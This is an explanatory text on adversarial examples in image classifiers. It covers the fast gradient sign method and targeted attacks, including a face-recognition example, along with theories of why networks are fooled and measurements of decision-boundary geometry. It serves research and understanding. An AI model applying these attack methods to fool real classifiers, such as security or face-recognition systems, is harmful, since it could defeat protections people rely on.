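The fast gradient sign method, which Kang and colleagues applied to their digits, comes from the paper that introduced the panda. That paper followed up a discovery by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Given an image x and a wrong label l of their choice, they looked for the smallest perturbation r that would make a network label x + r as l while keeping every pixel value within its permitted range. An exact solution is usually too hard to find, so they approximated one with L-BFGS, a standard optimisation algorithm, changing the image over many steps to make the chosen label more probable while penalising large changes.

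They found such a perturbation for every image they tried, on several networks. In one demonstration, AlexNet labelled every altered photograph "ostrich", and the average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. Random changes do far less damage. When the researchers added noise with a typical size of 1 to MNIST digits, people could hardly read them, yet a classifier still got 51% right. Perturbations found by the search, with a typical size of only about 0.06, cut the accuracy of the networks they targeted to zero.

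Goodfellow writes in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) that he coined the term "adversarial examples" while helping to write the 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues. He also credits Battista Biggio and colleagues with publishing similar gradient-based attacks slightly earlier that year. The Szegedy paper offered only a tentative explanation, that adversarial examples lie in "pockets" of the input space so improbable that random sampling hardly ever finds them.

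### A change of 0.007

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2015), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used GoogLeNet, trained on the thousand classes of ImageNet. It labelled their photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They then moved the pixel values up or down by 0.007, and the network labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. (A later blog post by Goodfellow rounds these figures to 60% and 99%.)

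An ordinary image file stores each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255. GoogLeNet converts these to real numbers on a different scale, and on that scale 0.007 is about one step, such as the difference between 130 and 131. The scale matters when comparing budgets, because 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1 would be nearly two steps.

According to Goodfellow, in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, the researchers changed the 32-bit numbers that the network takes as input, and the change is too small to alter the 8-bit version of the picture. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) also reports that a standard 8-bit PNG file can't store the change. These accounts don't quite fit the description of 0.007 as one step, since a change of a full step would survive rounding. Either way, the change is no larger than the smallest difference an ordinary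 image file can record.

Goodfellow and colleagues use this limit to argue that the network's answer is a mistake. Cameras and image files discard differences smaller than one step, so two pictures that differ by less than that could be recordings of the same scene, and a classifier should give them the same label. People would agree, but the argument doesn't depend on their judgment.

### The fast gradient sign method

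Gradient descent adjusts the weights to lower the loss. The fast gradient sign method keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixel values to raise it. The perturbation is

η = ε sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)),

where x is the image, y its correct label, θ the network's weights, J the loss and ε the budget. The attacker then adds η to x.

The attacker first runs the panda photograph through the network and calculates the loss for the label "panda", which is −ln 0.577, or about 0.55. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, then gives the rate at which this loss would change with each pixel value. The attacker uses only the signs of these rates, raising a pixel value by ε where the rate is positive and lowering it by ε where the rate is negative. If any value ends up outside the permitted range, the attacker moves it back to the nearest limit. After the change, the network gave "gibbon" 99.3%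 of the probability, which left at most 0.7% for "panda", so the loss rose to at least 4.96.

The method can discard the sizes of the gradient's entries because the budget limits the change to each pixel value separately. Suppose an image has only three pixel values, and the loss changes with them at rates of 0.2, −0.05 and 0.01. If each value may move by at most 0.007, moving all three by the full amount in the direction that raises the loss gives the largest predicted rise, 0.007 × (0.2 + 0.05 + 0.01) = 0.00182. Changes in proportion to the rates, with the largest set to 0.007, would give only about 0.0015, because they leave most of the budget for the second and third values unused.

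This calculation assumes that the rates stay the same over the whole step. If they don't, the loss may rise less than predicted. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* that even when the loss does rise, a wrong label isn't guaranteed. The method also doesn't look for the smallest perturbation that works. It is faster than the older L-BFGS search because it needs only one gradient calculation instead of many.

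### Why the answer was "gibbon"

The formula uses only the correct label, "panda". It describes an untargeted attack, which is designed to make the correct label less probable without specifying a replacement such as "gibbon".

The network's own probabilities influence which label takes over. When the loss is the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability, its gradient is

∇ₓJ = Σ pₖ(∇ₓzₖ − ∇ₓz_y),

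where the sum runs over all the wrong labels k, pₖ is the probability the network gives to label k, and zₖ is its logit. Each term is the direction that moves the image from the correct label toward one wrong label, and the labels that the network already considers most likely count the most. GoogLeNet gave 42.3% of its probability to labels other than "panda". If "gibbon" had a large part of that, the perturbation would mostly have pointed toward "gibbon". But Goodfellow and colleagues don't report its probability before the change, and a label with a small share can also win if its logit responds strongly to the same pixels.

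Wiyatno and colleagues warn that untargeted attacks on ImageNet may produce trivial errors, because some of its classes are as similar as Siberian huskies and Alaskan malamutes. Some researchers therefore target the label to which the network assigns the lowest probability. To do this with the fast gradient sign method, they replace y with the target label t and subtract the perturbation, giving x − ε sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, t)). This lowers the loss for t and so makes t more probable. Attackers often repeat the step several times with a smaller ε, recalculating the gradient each time.

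A targeted attack tries to make a classifier give a particular wrong label. In an example from Goodfellow, an attacker who wants to enter a secure building needs a face-recognition system to mistake him for somebody with permission to enter. Szegedy and colleagues had run a targeted attack with "ostrich" as the chosen label, and a programming tutorial, Codewords' *Neural networks are magical*, teaches readers to make a network label a panda a vulture. So there is no reason to think that pandas and gibbons have a special connection in GoogLeNet.

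### Many small changes in the same direction

Goodfellow and colleagues explain the panda by the behaviour of weighted sums with very many terms. Suppose a classifier with two labels computes one score, the weighted sum w·x, which is the gap between its two logits. After a perturbation η, it becomes

w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η.

To raise the score as much as possible within the budget, an attacker adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative, so η = ε sign(w). Every term of w·η is then positive. With n pixel values and weights of average magnitude m, the score rises by εmn. The opposite perturbation lowers it by the same amount.

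Networks for ImageNet commonly take pictures 224 pixels wide and 224 high, with three values per pixel, so n = 150,528. Suppose the weights have an average magnitude m of 0.01 and each pixel value changes by ε = 0.007. Each change then shifts the score by only about 0.00007, but if all the shifts have the same sign, they add up to about 10.5. If the signs of the changes are random, most of the shifts cancel, and the typical total is 0.00007 × √150,528, or about 0.03, which is almost 400 times smaller.

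A confidence of 95% corresponds to a gap of ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.94, between two logits. A random perturbation that lowers this gap by 0.03 leaves the confidence at 94.9%. A perturbation aligned with the weights changes the gap to about −7.6, and the classifier then assigns the other label 99.95% confidence.

GoogLeNet computes more than a single weighted sum, but its logits moved by a comparable amount. Before the change, it gave "panda" a probability of 57.7%, so "gibbon" had at most 42.3%. Afterwards it gave "gibbon" 99.3%, which left at most 0.7% for "panda". The gap between the two logits therefore shifted by at least 5.3, and by about 9 if "gibbon" started at 1%.

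Goodfellow and colleagues compare this to steganography, the hiding of messages inside pictures. To a person, the panda is by far the strongest signal in the altered image, but a weighted sum responds to whatever lines up with its weights, however faint. The researchers expect neural networks to behave similarly because their designers deliberately make them nearly linear. ReLU networks are piecewise linear, and even networks built from curved units usually operate where the curves are almost straight, because gradient descent works better there. On this account, the near-linearity that makes networks easy to train also makes them easy to attack.

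### Tests on digits and small photographs

If the explanation is right, the method should also work on simple linear classifiers. Goodfellow and colleagues trained logistic regression, which converts one weighted sum into a probability, to distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of ordinary digits and 99% of digits altered with ε = 0.25. The linear approximation is exact for this classifier, so no other perturbation that changes each pixel by at most ε could cause more errors.

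They also attacked maxout networks, which are piecewise linear too because each unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums. For comparison, they included a radial basis function (RBF) network, which is not piecewise linear.

| Classifier | Test images | ε | Errors on altered images | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single layer with softmax | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
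| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

The budgets are much larger than the one used for the panda. MNIST pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a budget of 0.25 lets each pixel change by about 64 of the 255 steps between black and white, which anyone can see. Goodfellow and colleagues justify this budget by noting that each pixel essentially records ink or no ink, and that people can still read the digits.

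The RBF network made errors on more than half of the altered digits, but its confidence fell from an average of 60.6% on ordinary digits to almost zero on those it got wrong. Its confidence can fall this low because its outputs don't have to add up to 100%. This is what one would expect if linearity causes the confident errors. But the RBF network is also a much less capable classifier, which weakens the comparison. When the researchers tried to build deeper networks with enough curvature to resist the attack, none of them could fit even the training examples well.

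Goodfellow and colleagues took a handwritten 4 and moved it along the direction given by the fast gradient sign method, recording the maxout network's ten logits as the step size ε went from negative to positive. The logits changed in nearly straight segments. The correct label had the highest logit only in a narrow range around the original digit, and wrong labels persisted over wide, continuous stretches on either side. In this direction, at least, the network's errors fill a broad region. If adversarial examples occurred only in tiny, scattered pockets, the label should have changed back soon after each error.

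### Whether linearity is enough

In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) accept that small changes can add up but argue that this explains little. They point out that the score w·x is also a sum of n terms. If the weights and pixel values keep the same typical sizes as n grows, the score grows in proportion to the shift caused by the perturbation.

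They tested this on the same task of distinguishing 3s from 7s. They enlarged the digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which multiplied the number of dimensions by 51, and added a little noise to both versions. A linear support vector machine, another classifier based on one weighted sum, misclassified 2.7% of the digits at either size. Making it misclassify 99% of them required an average change per pixel of about 0.16 for the small digits and 0.155 for the large ones, so the extra dimensions made it hardly any easier to fool.

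The value of εmn depends on the average weight size, m, as well as the number of terms, n. If every pixel in a picture is repeated fifty times, weights one-fiftieth of the original size produce exactly the same scores. The number of terms is then fifty times larger, but mn has not changed. The earlier calculation assumed that m was 0.01, and a classifier trained on larger pictures could well have smaller weights.

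The result would be different if the extra pixels carried independent information. If pixel values vary independently around zero, their contributions to the score largely cancel, so the score grows only in proportion to √n, while the aligned perturbation still shifts it in proportion to n. With the earlier weights and pixel values with a typical magnitude of 0.5, ordinary scores would be around 1.9, far smaller than the shift of 10.5. Tanay and Griffin created their new pixels by interpolation, so most of them nearly repeat their neighbours, and the experiment barely tests the independent case. Photographs fall between these two cases, because neighbouring pixels are usually similar but not identical.

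Tanay and Griffin also constructed a linear problem with no adversarial examples. Each picture has 100 × 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half and either solid black or solid white in the right. The trained classifier gives weights close to zero to the left half and nearly equal weights to all 5,000 pixels in the right. Moving a picture whose right half is black to the decision boundary turns that half grey. Moving the picture the same distance again turns that half white, and people would then also put the picture in the other class.

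If each weight on the right is 0.01, the scores of the two classes are 0 and 50 and the boundary is at 25. A perturbation of 0.007 per pixel shifts the score by 0.35, which is 1.4% of the distance to the boundary. The perturbation adds up over thousands of pixels, but so does the visible difference between the classes. A linear classifier with thousands of inputs therefore has adversarial examples only if it also responds strongly to combinations of pixels that hardly differ between the classes.

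The perturbations that fool linear classifiers on MNIST digits are plainly visible, while those that fool GoogLeNet are not, and Tanay and Griffin's remaining objection is that the two also differ in kind. The weights that distinguish 3s from 7s look roughly like an average 3 minus an average 7, so a perturbation along them adds some of one digit and removes some of the other. GoogLeNet's perturbation looks like meaningless fine-grained noise. Goodfellow and colleagues had written that people would not readily recognise the digit perturbation as having anything to do with 3s and 7s. The two groups disagree partly because Goodfellow and colleagues meant the signs of the weights, which give a barely relevant pixel at the edge the same strength as one in the middle of a stroke, whereas Tanay and Griffin looked at the weights themselves.

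The linear account explains how changes too small to see can have a large combined effect, why their direction matters so much more than their size, and why one gradient calculation is often enough. It doesn't explain why training makes GoogLeNet so sensitive to invisible patterns, or predict which collections of images will produce that sensitivity. Tanay and Griffin propose that the boundary tilts until it lies close to the images (see "Where the boundary lies around ordinary images"). The question remains open. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, list local linearity as one of several proposed explanations and still describe the origin of adversarial examples as mysterious.

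### What the network had learned about pandas

Goodfellow and colleagues conclude that classifiers like GoogLeNet do not learn the true concepts behind their labels. They compare what these networks learn to a Potemkin village, a row of fake house fronts that looks convincing only from the expected direction. The panda example supports part of this conclusion. The photograph is within about one brightness step per pixel of images that the network labels "gibbon", but nobody thinks so small a change can turn a panda into a gibbon. So the network's category differs from the human one for at least those images.

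The case gives much less information about how the network recognises pandas. Suppose a classifier's score depends mainly on black eye patches and white fur, but also has a small weight on each of thousands of other pixel patterns. On ordinary photographs the contributions of these patterns cancel, so they hardly affect the classifier's answers. An attacker who makes them all contribute in the same direction can still outweigh the eye patches and fur. Another classifier might ignore the eye patches and depend entirely on fine patterns that people can't see. Either could produce the result that Goodfellow and colleagues reported, so one successful attack doesn't show which kind of classifier GoogLeNet is. The section "Predictive patterns that people do not notice" describes experiments designed to distinguish these possibilities, which also bear on why a perturbation made for one network often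 works on another.

The network's top label for the perturbation alone was "nematode", a kind of worm, with only 8.2% confidence, so the perturbation does not contain a hidden gibbon. It has its effect in combination with the panda photograph. The rise in confidence from 57.7% to 99.3% means only that the perturbation moved the image well past the boundary, not that the altered picture resembles a gibbon more than the original resembled a panda.

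A single photograph can't establish how common the effect is. Better evidence comes from the error rates on whole test sets and from the "ostrich" pictures, which Szegedy and colleagues chose strictly at random. Even these rates apply only when someone chooses the perturbation. Goodfellow writes that adversarial examples are very unlikely to occur naturally, so the panda isn't evidence that GoogLeNet would often mistake an unaltered photograph of a panda for a gibbon.

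Networks trained only to tell classes apart share a weakness with Armstrong's learner, who used "small and black" to pick out dogs. Also teaching a network what the images in each class look like was not enough by itself to prevent errors on altered images. Goodfellow and colleagues tested the multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine, which learns the distribution of the digits as well as their labels. It misclassified only 0.88% of ordinary MNIST digits but 97.5% of digits altered with ε = 0.25. They allow that some other training of this kind might help.

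In most of these experiments, no one labels the altered pictures. Researchers copy the label from the original and keep the change small enough to be confident that the class is the same. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow describes this as a way to avoid having people label arbitrary images, and says many readers wrongly think the point is that the change is invisible. He would rather test classifiers on every possible input. To confuse a network, he photographed an apple in a mesh bag, and he counts the unaltered photograph as an adversarial example. With a limit of 0.007 on the change, experiments test only pictures very close to a labelled photograph. A network could correctly label everything within that distance of every panda photograph and still mislabel many other pictures as pandas.

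## Where the boundary lies around ordinary images

Test accuracy depends on which side of the decision boundary each test image falls, but not on how far it is from the boundary. A network can therefore label nearly every photograph correctly while its boundary passes within one brightness step per pixel of most of them. This closeness is still surprising, because one would expect a boundary between pandas and gibbons to lie in the wide gap between them. Researchers have proposed several explanations, and by 2026 they had measurements to compare with them.

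### A boundary that leans toward the images

Tanay and Griffin found the linear explanation incomplete and proposed a mechanism they call boundary tilting. Training and test images occupy only a thin part of the input space, and the boundary has to cross that part somewhere between the classes. The boundary also extends outside that part, where no images constrain it, and there it can run alongside the images at a very small distance.

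Suppose each image has two coordinates, x and y. Images of one class have x = 1 and images of the other have x = −1. The coordinate y measures a faint pattern, with a typical size of 0.001 in both classes. The line x = 0 separates the classes, and every image is at a distance of 1 from it. The line x + 100y = 0 separates them just as well, because 100y is typically about 0.1, too small to change the sign of the sum. But this line is almost parallel to the x-axis, near which the images lie, and its distance from the point (1, 0) is only 1/√(1 + 100²), or about 0.01. Lowering y by slightly more than 0.01 therefore changes the label, even though x is still 1 and anyone who judges by x sees the same image.

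For data with a bell-shaped spread in both coordinates, Tanay and Griffin calculated how many labels change when the boundary tilts. If the variances are v₁ along x and v₂ along y, tilting the boundary from an angle θ₁ to an angle θ₂ changes the labels of a share

(1/π)[arctan(√(v₂/v₁) tan θ₂) − arctan(√(v₂/v₁) tan θ₁)]

of the data. With variances of 1 and 0.000001, a tilt from 9° to 81° changes only 0.2% of the labels. If y doesn't vary at all, no label changes at any angle short of 90°, so no amount of testing on such data could detect the tilt.

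Training may not remove the tilt either. In a linear classifier, which computes a single weighted sum, gradient descent leaves the weight on y at its random starting value if y is zero in every example. If y varies slightly, chance correlations with the label can make the weight large. Tanay and Griffin found that regularisation, a penalty on large weights, controls the tilt of linear classifiers. With a strong penalty, the boundary approaches the one midway between the average images of the two classes, while with a weak penalty the classifier overfits by tilting along directions in which the images hardly vary.

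Some tilt is useful, because a faint pattern can carry information about the class. Tanay and Griffin therefore distinguish the tilt a classifier needs to reach the lowest possible error rate from any further tilt, which brings the boundary closer to the images without improving accuracy.

The analysis covers only flat boundaries, and the paper calls its picture of deep networks a severe oversimplification. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) extends the analysis by conjecturing that adversarial training, which uses altered copies of the examples, removes the boundary's tilt along low-variance directions. Perturbations that fool such a network would then have to follow directions in which natural images vary substantially, so they would look more meaningful to people.

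### On and off the data manifold

Natural images occupy a thin part of the input space, which researchers often call the data manifold. A manifold is a smooth shape that can have far fewer dimensions than the space around it, like a curve or a bent sheet in a room. On one account, a network is reliable on the data manifold because its training examples lie there, but unreliable just outside it. Adversarial perturbations would then work by moving an image off the manifold. Boundary tilting is one way this could happen.

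The account can't be complete, because Salvatore and colleagues report that Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) found adversarial examples on the manifold too. An on-manifold adversarial example is a plausible image, such as the same panda with its head turned very slightly. It could appear in a test set, where it would count as an ordinary error. An accurate network makes few such errors, but the images it labels correctly may still lie close to ones it gets wrong.

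In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied this possibility with artificial data whose manifold they knew exactly. Each input is a list of d numbers, which gives a point in d dimensions. Half of the points lie on a sphere of radius 1 and half on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre, and the classifier has to identify which sphere a point comes from. Several of the networks they trained labelled most random points correctly, but those points were close to others that the networks got wrong. The researchers hypothesize that the same happens with images, because a small error rate on a high-dimensional manifold is enough to put an error near almost every point.

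Suppose, for example, that a network mislabels one in ten million points of the inner sphere, so a test on a million random points would probably find no error. In three dimensions, the errors could form a tiny spot at the north pole, and half of the sphere would be at least a quarter turn away. When d is 500, a random point's coordinate along any axis has a typical size of 1/√500, or about 0.045, so almost the whole surface lies near the equator. If the errors again fill a cap around the north pole, the cap begins 5.2 times that far from the equator, at a height of about 0.23. Half of all points are therefore within about 0.23 of an error, and 99% are within about 0.34, whereas two random points are typically 1.41 apart.

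Spreading the errors out would put more points near an error. By the isoperimetric inequality, which *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) applies to the same two spheres, a cap has fewer points within a given distance of it than any other set of the same size. So in 500 dimensions, a network with this error rate can't keep its errors further from typical points than the cap does.

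But dimension alone doesn't force a classifier to make errors. Comparing a point's distance from the centre with 1.15 is enough to label every point correctly, and a point must move by at least 0.15 before this rule mislabels it. The networks fit their examples without learning this rule.

A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example also fails on the spheres, as *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) points out. In high dimensions, two points on the outer sphere are typically 1.84 apart, but a point on the outer sphere is only about 1.64 from one on the inner sphere, so the classifier mislabels most of the outer sphere. The paper instead links every pair of points whose distance is below a threshold slightly above 1.41. This links almost all points on the inner sphere to one another and leaves those on the outer sphere isolated. A classifier based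 on this pattern is nearly perfect even under attack. A different inductive bias thus removes the problem without changing the data, although this bias suits these spheres unusually well.

### When adversarial examples are inevitable

The calculation for the spheres assumes that the classifier makes some errors. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved results that don't need this assumption. They consider the ε-expansion of a region, meaning all points within distance ε of it. In high dimensions, the expansion of any region that isn't too small covers almost the whole space. If the points that a classifier assigns to other classes form such a region, almost every point of a given class is within a short distance of that region.

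Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, give the version for images whose pixel values run from 0 to 1, so that the input space is a cube with sides of length 1. Suppose the classifier assigns less than half of the cube to a class. Then a random image of that class is either misclassified already or within a distance ε of a different label, with probability at least

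1 − U e^(−πε²)/(2πε),

where U is the highest density that the class reaches anywhere in the cube. If the class is spread evenly over half of the cube, U is 2, and for ε = 1 the probability is at least 98.6%. For an image with 150,528 pixel values, a change of total length 1 is about two-thirds of a brightness step per value.

The theorem holds even for a perfect classifier, but under its definition every change of label is an adversarial example. If the classifier is perfect, the altered input may really belong to the other class, as Tanay and Griffin's half-black pictures do once the black half turns white. So the theorem doesn't prove that people would still see the original class.

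Its main weakness is the quantity U. Real photographs of a class don't spread evenly over half of the cube. If they all lie in a region of volume V, the density must reach at least 1/V somewhere, and for a small enough V the guaranteed probability falls below zero and rules nothing out. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues cite a result by Pal and colleagues that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is localised in this way, meaning that nearly all of its images lie in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. If the classes are also far enough apart, a robust classifier does exist.

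To find out whether real images are localised, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues used photographs of vegetable seeds and food, and pictures from ten image generators. They fitted a box around the images of each class, with its sides along the directions in which those images vary most and least. For seeds at 32 by 32 pixels, the average box had about the same volume as one with every side 0.45 long, which over 3,072 dimensions is about 10⁻¹⁰⁶⁷ of the cube's volume. At 96 by 96 pixels, the equivalent side was only 0.054. The theorem guarantees nothing for volumes this small and perturbations of realistic size.

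There were far fewer photographs than dimensions, so the researchers filled out each class with rotated, cropped, filtered and compressed copies, about a hundred for each seed photograph. The boxes may therefore understate how much the seed photographs vary. The measured volumes are so small that this probably doesn't affect the conclusion about localisation. For real images, the researchers consider it generally intractable to check whether the classes are far enough apart.

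Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues then trained 192 networks, including some with defences, on the same three collections at widths from 64 to 400 pixels. As the resolution rose, a smaller average change per pixel was enough to fool a network on 90% of the images it had labelled correctly. Tanay and Griffin had found almost no such effect when they enlarged images of digits, but their extra pixels mostly repeated the old ones. The 2026 experiment started with large photographs and shrank them, so the larger versions contained more detail. The theorem doesn't explain the trend, because its assumptions fail for these images. The researchers leave open how much of the trend comes from the geometry of the data and how much from the design of the networks.

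### How much of the input space a class fills

Salvatore and colleagues study the region that a network assigns to a class, rather than the region that natural images occupy. They define a network's perceptual manifold for "cat" as the set of all possible images that it labels "cat" with more than 90% confidence. They hypothesize that this region extends in so many directions that any image is close to it.

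To sample the region, they start with an image whose pixel values are random numbers between 0 and 1. They compute how the logarithm of the probability of "cat" changes with each pixel value, take a small step that raises it, and move any value outside the range back to the nearest limit. They repeat this until the confidence passes 90%, keep the result, and start again with a new random image. They use up to a million such samples to estimate the region's dimension in two ways.

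The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples vary in different directions. If the variances along the main directions are λ₁, λ₂ and so on, it equals (Σλ)²/Σλ². Three equal variances give a ratio of 3, while variances of 100, 1 and 1 give 1.04, because nearly all the variation is along one line.

The two-nearest-neighbours estimate instead uses distances between samples. For each sample, the researchers divide the distance to its second-nearest neighbour by the distance to its nearest. On a manifold of d dimensions, the chance that this ratio exceeds r is r^(−d), so the median ratio is 2^(1/d), which is 1.41 for 2 dimensions, 1.035 for 20 and 1.0014 for 500. This estimate can follow a curved surface, which the participation ratio can't, but it is too low unless the number of samples grows exponentially with the dimension. Salvatore and colleagues therefore treat the high values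 as lower bounds.

They applied both methods to a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.8% accuracy on ordinary test images and zero robust accuracy. The participation ratio of its class regions was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for natural images of a class. The neighbour estimate was at least 500 for the regions and about 20 for the natural images. On ImageNet, the region for a class in a standard ResNet-50 had a participation ratio above 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for natural images.

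The gap also appears in CLIP, a network trained to match images with text rather than to learn fixed labels. CLIP scores how similar an image is to a caption. The researchers counted scores of at least 0.6 as confident matches, although real photographs usually reach only about 0.3. The participation ratio was above 135,000, and about the same for "a photo of a bedroom" as for a caption of random letters.

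The figure of 3,060 largely reflects the noise images from which the search starts. A million images of pure noise with 3,072 pixel values each would have a participation ratio of about 3,063 without any network, and in a standard network the search hardly changes the noise before it reaches the required confidence. The result does show that almost any noise image is very close to one the network confidently classifies as "cat", but it gives less information about the shape of the "cat" region around actual photographs.

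To connect dimension with distance, Salvatore and colleagues model a class region as an ellipsoid with d dimensions inside an input space with D dimensions, and place it and an image at random. The expected squared distance between them is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max{0, √(d/6) − R}²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1 has an average square of 1/6, so each of the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no width adds 1/6. In the other d directions, only the part of the separation that extends beyond the ellipsoid's surface counts. With D = 3,072, a 20-dimensional ellipsoid is at a squared distance of about 509, almost the same as that between two random images, which is 512.

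When the ellipsoid has all 3,072 dimensions, the squared distance in the researchers' simulation drops to about 50. (The formula gives about 11 for the same radii because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere.) An attacker needs much less than 50. The usual budget for CIFAR-10, 8 of the 255 brightness steps per pixel value, allows a squared distance of at most about 3. The model therefore supports the direction of the effect but doesn't reproduce its size.

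If the hypothesis is right, more robust networks should have class regions that have fewer dimensions and lie farther away. Salvatore and colleagues checked this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public ranking by robust accuracy. As robust accuracy rose, both dimension estimates fell, and the most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250 and a neighbour estimate of about 150. The squared distance covered by searches starting from noise rose from nearly zero to about 600. Searches starting from natural photographs covered slightly shorter distances, and networks whose class regions were far from noise also had them far from photographs. A set of ImageNet networks followed the same pattern.

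The dimension also varied between classes in the same network. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, the regions for "horse", "dog" and "deer" had participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80, and some samples from them were recognisable pictures of the animals. In another network, with 43% robust accuracy, the ratios ranged from 1,397 to 3,016, and every sample looked like noise.

These correlations don't establish that high dimension causes the vulnerability. In a robust network, small changes have little effect on the output, so the search has to change the noise a lot before the network becomes confident. If those changes add similar patterns to every sample, the participation ratio falls. In that case, dimension and distance may both measure the same robustness. The claim that a network can't become robust without lower-dimensional class regions remains a hypothesis.

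### Distance and curvature in many directions

Paiton and colleagues measured the boundary around 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, all of which the networks labelled correctly. For each image, they searched for the shortest change that alters the label, then for the shortest one at right angles to the first, and so on until they had 50 mutually perpendicular directions. They did this for two architectures, each with one network trained on ordinary images and one trained adversarially.

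The table gives the accuracy of the two ResNet-50 networks when each image moves a fixed distance along the first or the tenth direction. The researchers scaled the results to each network's accuracy on the whole test set. A move of length 0.25 changes each pixel value by slightly more than one brightness step on average.

| Length of the change | Ordinary training, 1st direction | Ordinary training, 10th direction | Adversarial training, 1st direction | Adversarial training, 10th direction |
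|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% | 95.3% | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| 0.1 | 51.4% | 83.8% | 86.3% | 90.8% |
| 0.25 | 1.9% | 10.5% | 79.9% | 90.8% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 65.4% | 87.2% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 36.3% | 73.6% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 2.7% | 17.3% |

With ordinary training, even in the tenth direction, the boundary was within 0.25 of 89 of the 100 images and within 0.5 of all of them. The distance grew slowly up to the fiftieth direction, where the changes to the images were still hard to see. For the adversarially trained network, the changes became noticeable at about the twentieth direction.

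The boundary could still have been much further away in directions between these. Paiton and colleagues therefore chose 100 random mixtures of the directions for each image and searched for the boundary along each one. In most cases the distance changed smoothly from one direction to the next, though the boundary was occasionally much further away. They could report a distance only if they reached the boundary before the limits of the permitted pixel values, which they did for at least 40% of the mixtures in the ordinary network and 60% in the adversarially trained one.

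These results are evidence against the early idea that adversarial examples occupy isolated pockets, and against a later proposal that sharp spikes in the boundary cause them. They are consistent with the broad regions of error that Goodfellow and colleagues found along a single direction, and they extend that finding to many directions at once.

They also show that tilting a single flat boundary isn't enough. The shortest path to a flat boundary meets it at a right angle, so any direction perpendicular to that path runs parallel to the boundary and never reaches it. A CIFAR-10 image has at most nine boundaries with other classes. If all nine were flat, an exact search would find at most nine directions, but this one found 50 for every image. The search is approximate and the pixel limits complicate the geometry, but the slow growth in distance is hard to explain unless the boundary bends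 around the image. Tilting is still compatible with the measurements if a curved boundary can lean toward the images in many directions. A direct test would check whether the closest directions are those in which natural images vary least, but Paiton and colleagues don't report that comparison.

The researchers measured the boundary's curvature for 50 of the images, in ten directions each. The boundary of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces joined at creases, so its curvature is zero or undefined. They therefore trained networks with a smooth unit, which had little effect on accuracy. At every point they examined, the boundary curved toward the image in some directions and away from it in others. It was more curved near adversarial examples than between two test images, and more curved in the directions found by the search than in random ones.

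Adversarial training made the boundary flatter as well as more distant. The flattening is compatible with the linear explanation, in which near-linear behaviour causes the vulnerability. That explanation concerns how steadily the logits change as an image moves, whereas curvature describes the shape of the surface where two logits are equal, and a flat surface can be very close to an image or far from it.

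Five networks trained on MNIST from different random seeds had boundaries at similar distances from ordinary images, and the distances varied less between seeds than between images. D'Amour and colleagues found that the seed strongly affects which unusual images a network gets wrong, but it apparently has much less effect on how close the boundary comes to ordinary ones.

Adversarial training also made the wrong labels across the boundary from an image more varied, for eight of the ten classes in the ResNet-50 and six in the larger WideResNet-70. Paiton and colleagues take this to mean that an image's neighbours in the input space correspond less closely to classes with similar meanings. However, some of the perturbations looked more meaningful. In pictures of ships that the robust network labelled as cars, the perturbation had added shapes like wheels.

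*Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume* (Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko, 2026) estimated the amount of boundary instead of its distance from each image. The researchers sampled points in a chosen part of the input space and used the fast gradient sign method to find how many lay within a small distance of a boundary. Among convolutional networks that differed in a regularisation setting, those with less boundary were more accurate on ordinary images. The relationship was less stable in networks without convolutional layers. A smaller, smoother boundary may therefore accompany better accuracy, but a boundary with a small area can still run very close to the images.

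These measurements don't show whether the boundary comes so close by accident or because this helps the network classify images. In the two-coordinate example, y had no connection with the label, so the tilt served no purpose. If y had been slightly higher on average in one class, the same sensitivity to y could have improved test accuracy by helping the classifier label difficult images correctly.

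## Predictive patterns that people do not notice

Tanay and Griffin accepted that some tilt in a boundary improves accuracy, but blamed the harmful part on overfitting. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue instead that much of the sensitivity that makes networks vulnerable is useful. On their account, ordinary photographs contain patterns that people don't notice but that predict the label on new images too. Because training rewards only accuracy, a network learns these patterns along with visible features such as ears and tails, and an adversarial perturbation works by reversing the unnoticed patterns.

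### Useful and robust features

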